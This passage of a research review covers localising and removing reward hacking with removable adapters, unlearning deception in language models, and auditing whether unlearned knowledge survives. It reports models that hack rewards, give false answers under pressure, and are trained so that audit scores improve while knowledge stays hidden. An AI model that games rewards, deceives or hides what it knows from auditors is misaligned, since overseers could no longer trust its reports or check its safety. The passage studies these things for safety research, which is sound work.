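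$$\Delta k \propto 0.4(1-p) - 0.5p = 0.4 - 0.9p$$

$$\Delta f \propto 0.4(1-p) - 0.5p + 2 \times 0.1(1-p) = 0.6 - 1.1p$$

The kept adapter stops changing at $p=0.44$ and the removable one at $p=0.55$. Between these values, every step raises $f$ and lowers $k$, so the two adapters push the hack rate in opposite directions. If the frozen model would hack 30% of the time, then $b=-0.85$. Once $k$ has fallen to −4, deleting the removable adapter leaves log-odds of $b+k=-4.85$, or a hack rate of 0.8%.

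In this account, the kept adapter counteracts the hacking in the removable one, and it continues to suppress hacking after the removable one is deleted. Cloud and colleagues looked for a similar opposing effect in the tree-story experiment. The calculation treats hacking as a single tendency that is the same with and without the prompt, and nobody has tested it on GRAFT. If the calculation is right, hacking is zero after the deletion partly because the kept adapter suppresses it, and a little further training might undo that suppression.

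The model may also have stopped following this kind of instruction. The prompt told it to report failure if it found no exploit, rather than solve the task normally. Ward and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the model always tried to solve the task honestly, so it disobeyed that instruction too. They note that ignoring such a request may be undesirable, and offer the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a propensity.

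Tang and Khanna (2026) found a clear case of this side effect in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*. They studied two 32-billion-parameter models that, under pressure, gave false answers to questions they could answer correctly. One training method made the models answer as if the pressure were absent. Deception fell from 50% and 67% to 2.5% and 0.7%, and scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. But the models also learned to ignore their instructions more widely. They kept only 2 of 30 secrets that a prompt asked them to keep, down from 28 and 27. Giving GRAFT's ablated model other unusual but harmless instructions would show whether it has the same problem.

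A prompt can also fail to bring out a behaviour because it lacks the right cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions it gave harmful or hostile answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When asked to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the code it had trained on, it gave such answers 25% of the time. The Terminal Wrench hacks came from AI systems that had received the hacking prompt, but the researchers removed that prompt from the training data. The prompt may therefore be a poor cue for what the model learned from those hacks. A closer test would be to give the ablated model the first few steps of a recorded hack and see whether it continues.

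### Three explanations for the low hack rates

Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why the kept adapter might learn little from undetected hacks. The first is inoculation, which makes the updates smaller, and the second is absorption, which sends less of each update to the kept adapter. Both also came up in connection with the Spanish experiment. The third, which they call pre-empted exploration, is that once the model earns the reward with a hack that the monitor catches, it has little to gain from finding another kind.

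Pre-empted exploration fits the Qwen3-8B result, where undetected kinds of hack never became common. It can't explain the toy runs in which the model kept producing those hacks, or the Qwen3-32B test, where the training attempts were fixed in advance.

Inoculation could contribute to the results in all of the experiments. *Inoculation adapters* rely on it directly. Developers train an adapter to show the unwanted behaviour, freeze it, attach it while the model learns the task, and remove it before deployment. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such methods balanced suppressing unwanted traits and keeping useful ones better than several alternatives did, though with wide error margins. GRAFT did better than a version of this method on Qwen3-32B, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter doesn't fully explain GRAFT's results. However, GRAFT's removable adapter keeps learning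 during training, so it may simply inoculate better.

Absorption could also apply throughout, but the direct evidence from gradient norms is weak. None of the three explanations accounts for the 0% hacking rate under the hacking prompt. Each describes a way for the kept adapter to learn less from hacks, but a model that learned nothing from hacks would behave like the filtered model, which hacked on 30% of the tasks.

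### Nobody has retrained the ablated model on hacking

Ward and colleagues report no relearning attack on any of their ablated models, and no later study appears to have run one. It is therefore unknown whether these models would relearn reward hacking faster than other models would learn it for the first time.

A model's hack rate alone doesn't show how readily it will hack after further training. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,600 recorded solutions to the number game, 1.2% of which were hacks. The models still almost never hacked. But when reinforcement learning began, several started hacking within 100 steps, and the hack rates of two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, peaked at 80–90%. When the researchers removed the hacks from the recorded solutions and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout, so the two versions' hack rates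 differed only after reinforcement learning began.

Before adding GRAFT's adapters, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same recorded solutions, including the hacks, so that hacking would appear more reliably. The frozen weights therefore already make the model somewhat prone to hacking, and the ablated model might relearn it quickly even if the kept adapter encodes nothing about hacking. A fair reference for GRAFT would be the same fine-tuned model with only the anchor training.

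In a model without a removable adapter, reward hacking can return quickly after being suppressed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a flawed test as its reward until it hacked on 40% of attempts. Switching to a correct reward for 80 steps reduced this to 3%. When they restored the flawed test, hacking reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original training. The model had to discover the hacks the first time and may have retained that knowledge, so the faster return could come from the knowledge, a surviving inclination to hack, or both.

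Tang and Khanna fine-tuned their models directly on deceptive answers. Unlearning had reduced the deception rate to 1–7%, and ten fine-tuning steps raised it to 59–83%. The same fine-tuning made the original models deceive on only 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered honestly. This suggests that much of the deceptive behaviour survived unlearning, but the comparison is imperfect because the original models already deceived on most questions, and deception may have been harder to induce on the rest.

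For GRAFT, a relearning test that supplies examples of hacks would be easier to interpret than more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model that hacks on 1.6% of attempts produces only a third as many hacks to learn from as one that starts at 4.7%, so it could relearn more slowly for that reason alone. Fine-tuning the ablated model and the reference on the same few recorded hacks would remove that difference. Testing both on a different kind of hack would then show whether the examples had revived a general tendency to hack or taught only the kind of hack they contain.

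## Auditing a model when no filtered reference exists

Training a filtered reference is practical for a small model, but for a large commercial model it takes about as much computation as training the model itself. It would also cancel much of the computation that localization saves. Roland and colleagues get five versions of a model from one training run, but an auditor who wanted a filtered reference for every version would need five runs.

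Deeb and Roger's test needs no reference because its multiple-choice questions have a known guessing rate. Other audits compare the target with facts that no model has learned, or compare a model's activations before and after unlearning.

### Paraphrases and facts that no model has learned

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, July 2026) describes a setting small enough to have a reference, which the researchers used to check which tests would have worked without one. They invented eight facts, four for the forget set and four for the retain set, and fine-tuned an open model on three phrasings of each fact mixed with Wikipedia text. The reference received the same training without the forget facts. The retain facts were included so that going back to the model from before fine-tuning would not count as a solution.

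The experiments used nine models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and five random seeds for each, giving 45 combinations. Several unlearning methods at different settings then produced 820 candidate models.

The usual comparison checks whether a candidate gives the same output probabilities as the reference on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. Candidates that did well on it still had a loss on new paraphrases of the forget facts that averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned. A *nat* is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, so this difference makes the typical probability of the right answer about 17 times higher. The lower loss means that the models retained some information about the facts, whereas a higher loss would have suggested damage or over-unlearning.

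Even with a reference, an auditor can be misled by testing on the wrong sentences. Methods that train on a loss over particular phrasings suppressed mainly those phrasings, and a test on paraphrases excluded 77–87% of their candidates. Methods that edit the weights more directly also suppressed the paraphrases, but damaged the retain facts more.

The paraphrase test itself needs no reference. For each fact $x$, it computes

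$$\Delta(x) = L_{\text{candidate}}(x) - L_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where the base model is the one from before the extra training. It does this for the forget facts and for 16 invented facts of the same kind that nobody taught to any model. Suppose the base model has a loss of 9.0 on a forget fact and 8.5 on an untaught one, and the candidate has 6.4 and 8.6. The changes are −2.6 and +0.1. General damage should raise both, so the gap between them suggests leftover knowledge. A rank test then determines whether the gap across all the facts is larger than chance would produce.

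The test needs enough untaught facts to be able to exclude a candidate. Eight facts can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so with four forget facts and four untaught ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. Correcting for 20 candidates per combination requires a p-value of at most 1/400, so the test could not have excluded any candidate, however much knowledge the candidate retained. With 16 untaught facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, and the test excluded 498 of the 820 candidates. Adding untaught facts takes little effort because no model has to be trained on them.

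When applied to models of known status, the test rejected the model that had learned everything in all 45 combinations and accepted the reference in 44. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because only 28% of the 322 candidates that passed were demonstrably as close to the never-learned level as repeated training runs are to each other.

The researchers also faked forgetting in a model that had learned all the facts. They lowered its output scores for the forget answers by 10 but did not remove the facts themselves. This model passed the paraphrase test in 28 of the 45 combinations, and in 12 it also passed stricter checks that compared its losses with the reference's. A relearning attack would expose the fake at once, but tests that only run the model can miss it.

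### Why only 3 of 820 candidates passed

Yang and Yeung originally required a candidate for a certificate to pass the paraphrase test, have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retain facts, and complete a round trip. To complete the round trip, the candidate had to relearn the forget facts and then produce outputs on other text within 0.5 nats of the model's outputs before unlearning. Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all three conditions.

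The researchers then ran the same tests on the reference, which passed in only 1 of the 45 combinations. Even the model from before unlearning failed the retain threshold in 41 of them, because it had never learned the retain facts well enough to meet it. The figure of 3 in 820 therefore reflects the thresholds more than the unlearning methods.

With thresholds based on the reference's own results, 38 candidates passed across 15 combinations. These thresholds also allow for the surprisingly large differences between repeated training runs. Depending on the model family, a tenth of the facts differed between runs by at least 0.82 to 2.92 nats. Of the 38 passes, 29 came from the family with the noisiest runs, and only 4 remained when the strictest tolerance was applied to every family. An auditor without a reference could not set these thresholds.

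Yang and Yeung conclude that an auditor can certify a model without a reference only when untaught facts show what absence should look like. This fails if the model can infer the forgotten facts from what it retains. A model trained without the forgotten TOFU authors has a loss of about 0.5–2 nats on their facts, because the style of the answers makes them fairly easy to guess. Comparable new questions have a loss of about 8 nats. The paraphrase test rejected every TOFU candidate because no reasonable amount of forgetting would raise the loss to 8. In such cases, the researchers say the auditor should answer "uncertified". They also prove that no rule can always be right if two situations look the same to the auditor but require different thresholds.

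Virology is probably closer to TOFU than to the invented facts, because a model can infer some of it from general biology. A second problem is that applying the paraphrase test after ablation requires a base model that has not yet learned the target. An adapter added to a finished model has such a base, but a network trained from scratch with gradient routing does not, because its training includes the forget data from the start.

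Without a filtered reference model, a developer could invent a few dozen facts before training, add a random half to the forget data and leave the other half out. After ablation, the model should have about the same loss on paraphrases of both halves, unless its remaining parameters learned the planted facts. Random assignment makes the halves comparable without a base model. However, this test would only measure leakage of the planted facts, and knowledge that appears in hundreds of papers may leak more.

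Among the 820 candidates, the method closest to ablation learns which feedforward weights to set to zero. It had the highest pass rate under the revised thresholds, 16 out of 100, compared with 4% or less for the others. But it chooses those weights after training, and no published study appears to have run the paraphrase test on parameters designated before training.

### Forecasting recovery before an attack

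A relearning attack on a large model takes much less compute than training a filtered reference model, but it still requires fine-tuning, and its result depends on the attacker's settings. In *Measure, Don't Optimize* (August 2026), Song, Liu and colleagues tried to forecast that result from the model's activations. Their score, J-Access, measures how often a forgotten answer can still be read from the middle and later layers when the model doesn't output it.

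To read a layer, they use a *Jacobian lens*. It multiplies the layer's activations by an average estimate of how later layers would transform them, then lists the tokens that the result favours. The audit has four steps:

1. Ask questions that concern a forgotten author without containing the author's name.
2. Keep only the questions to which the model doesn't respond with any part of the name.
3. Check whether part of the name is among the ten most favoured tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions.
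4. Record the share of questions for which it is, $A$, and compare this share with two other models.

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reference}}}$$

If the shares were 38% for the unlearned model, 10% for the reference and 50% for the original, the score would be 28/40, or 0.7. A score of 0 means no more access than in the reference, and 1 means as much as in the original. The score requires no fine-tuning of the audited model, so an auditor can compute it before any attack. But it requires a filtered reference, and without one, the auditor has only the raw share.

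Song and colleagues audited 398 public models that had unlearned TOFU authors. In 85% of them the names were more accessible than in the reference, and the median score was 0.69. They then fine-tuned some of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher scores tended to recover more of the held-out facts, relative to what the reference gained from the same attack (rank correlation +0.35). The correlation was +0.33 after controlling for how well each model had appeared to forget and how much general ability it had kept.

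The correlation of 0.33 is modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in the ranks. The score predicted the speed of recovery better: its correlation with the number of steps to recovery was −0.70. An auditor would most want to sort the models that had already passed the ordinary test of forgetting, but among these the score's correlation with recovery was only +0.18.

The score can't predict which facts will return. The researchers tested how often it ranked a fact that came back above one that did not, using a version of the score that also looks for words from the answers. Chance would give 50%. When they fixed the direction of the prediction in advance, the score ranked the returning fact higher 50.4% of the time. Another analysis of the same version reached 55.5%. They suggest that unlearning blocks a shared route to many facts. If so, the score would roughly measure how blocked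 the route is, but which facts return first would depend on the attack.

The paper's title is a warning against training on the score. The researchers added a penalty on J-Access to an unlearning method and increased the penalty's weight.

| Weight of the penalty | J-Access | Revival after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.387 |

The J-Access score improved while the models became easier to attack. Among models that weren't trained on the score, however, low scores accompanied low revival rates. Two groups with scores of 0.05 and 0.09 had revival rates of 0.000 and 0.025. J-Access detects knowledge that one lens can read, so training against it rewards any change that makes the knowledge unreadable to that lens, even if the knowledge remains. Elazar and Goldberg's text classifiers similarly learned to defeat one adversary but remained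 readable to a new one.

An audit can easily become a training target. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (November 2026), Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh propose that companies give users evidence of deletion. They measure how much the log-probability of the user's text falls between the original model and the unlearned one, and compare this with the fall for retained text. For unlearning methods that score poorly, they train the model directly to widen the difference. The score for three methods then rises by more than 0.3, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

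This gives the company a number to report, but the model was trained to reach that number, so it is no longer independent evidence that the knowledge has been removed from the weights. In the second stage, the system drafts answers with the original model and rejects drafts that resemble the material to be forgotten. The deployed system therefore still includes the original weights and all the knowledge in them.

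An auditor could compute the raw access share for an ablated network using a lens fitted to that network, a set of questions and a list of telltale tokens. Questions about similar people or subjects absent from the training data could provide a rough zero point, since the signal disappeared for such unseen counterparts in Song and colleagues' tests. Choosing tokens would be harder for virology than for an invented author, because "virus" could be among the top ten tokens in any model that knows some biology. The forecasts of recovery also come from post-hoc unlearning. The relation between score and recovery might differ for ablated networks, and nobody appears to have tested it on one.

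### Comparing activations before and after deletion

A developer who deletes designated parameters still has the intact model, so a test that needs only the models before and after deletion would be convenient. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a test that inserts the unlearned model's activations into one layer of the original model. If the original model still gives a high probability to the right answer, the inserted activations must have contained most of the information it needed.

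Their score normally uses a reference to define complete removal. When they left the reference out, the ranking of 150 unlearned models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.994), but the scores no longer showed how close a model was to complete removal. An auditor could say that one model had removed more than another, but not whether either had removed enough. Auditing after ablation is harder still because the intact model's later layers include designated parameters, which might supply the answer themselves and make it look as if the remaining parameters held the knowledge. Inserting a reference's activations would reveal this, but without a reference the auditor would need another way to rule it out.

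Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, published in January, measure what the two versions have in common. Let $Y$ record whether a text belongs to the forget set, and let $B$ and $U$ be the activations it produces before and after unlearning. The information that $B$ gives about $Y$ has two parts:

$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{only } B} + I_{\text{shared}}$$

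The researchers call the shared part *residual knowledge*. To estimate it, they train one linear probe on each model's last hidden layer to tell forget texts from others, and push the two probes to make the same prediction for every text. If $\ell_B$ and $\ell_U$ are the probes' average losses in bits and $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before looking at any activations, then

$$I_{\text{shared}} \approx H(Y) - \frac{\ell_B + \ell_U}{2}$$

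With equal numbers of forget and other texts, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit, so an average loss of 0.59 bits gives 0.41 bits of residual knowledge. This was the result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after gradient ascent on TOFU. RMU left 0.08 bits, and a model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits.

The researchers then attacked the models. Residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60–0.71 with the success of fine-tuning attacks in three model families, and 0.45–0.56 with the success of an attack that removes a direction from the activations. The corresponding correlations for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data were 0.39–0.51 and 0.24–0.44. The paper describes the same figures both as correlations and as regression coefficients, so their exact size is uncertain, but the new measure predicted attack success better in every comparison.

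The amounts in bits are also doubtful. All the methods start from the same original model, so the shared part and the part found only in $B$ should add up to the same total for every method. For Llama, the total is 0.63 bits after gradient ascent and 0.89 after RMU. The estimate is also a lower bound, so a high value is much more informative than a low one. RMU has the lowest residual knowledge of the methods tested, yet the median RMU model in Song and colleagues' audit had a J-Access of 0.88, higher than most other methods. The two studies used different settings, but an auditor's conclusion about RMU could reverse depending on which test they ran.

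To audit a network with designated parameters, an auditor would need the intact and ablated models and labelled examples of forget text and other text, but no reference model. The examples would have to be chosen carefully, because a probe on almost any language model can tell virology papers from history essays, even if the model was not trained on any virology papers. TOFU avoids this problem because its forgotten and retained authors are of the same kind. For virology, the auditor could compare papers from the training data with similar papers held out of it. This would detect traces of particular papers but might miss general knowledge of the subject. Goel and colleagues applied their audit only to post-hoc unlearning, and no study appears to have used it after ablation.

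### Small reference models and extrapolation

Developers could also train small filtered models and use them to estimate what a large one would do. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) provides some support for this. Across ten training datasets, changes of dataset generally affected the losses of models with 57 million and 760 million parameters in similar ways, although the small ones took 175 times less computation to train. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were less reliable on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests that are close to what an audit of missing knowledge would measure.

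Training settings can matter as much as model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. When they trained a 125-million-parameter model with a very small learning rate, its ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a carefully tuned one-billion-parameter model. Such a ranking helps a developer choose between datasets, but an auditor needs to know the loss a large filtered model would have, which a ranking doesn't provide.

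The auditor also cannot measure the gap between filtered and unfiltered models at a small size and apply it to a larger model, because the gap grows with size. Rathi and Radford trained filtered models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and found that their loss on medical text improved more slowly with size than unfiltered models' loss did. At the largest size, the model trained with medical tokens hidden was only as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the model matched an ordinary one trained with about a 30th of the computation, so the reference also depends heavily on the choice of filter. Their smaller models were too weak to give any signal on medical exam questions, even without filtering.

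The GRAM experiments suggest how large extrapolation errors can be. The filtered models' compute ratio on the removed subjects fell from 0.67 at 50 million parameters to 0.49 at 800 million. A straight line fitted to the five sizes in that range, plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts 0.35 at 5 billion, and a power law predicts 0.39. The filtered model that Roland and colleagues trained at that size scored 0.42, and so did GRAM. An auditor who trusted either curve would have wrongly concluded that GRAM leaked, even though it matched the real reference. The straight line's error of 0.07 is also larger than the differences of 0.03 to 0.06 between GRAM and filtering after the attack at smaller sizes. The 5-billion-parameter scores come from single runs, so some of the error may be noise, but an extrapolation to a commercial model would have to extend much further.

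A developer could check an extrapolation by using it to predict the results of the largest reference model it can afford to train, then training that model. Small references may be more useful for testing the audits. Where ablated and filtered networks of the same size exist, researchers could measure how well the raw access share, residual knowledge or a planted-fact test distinguishes them, and whether that holds as the models grow. An audit that can't distinguish them at 800 million parameters is unlikely to be trustworthy on a model a hundred times larger.
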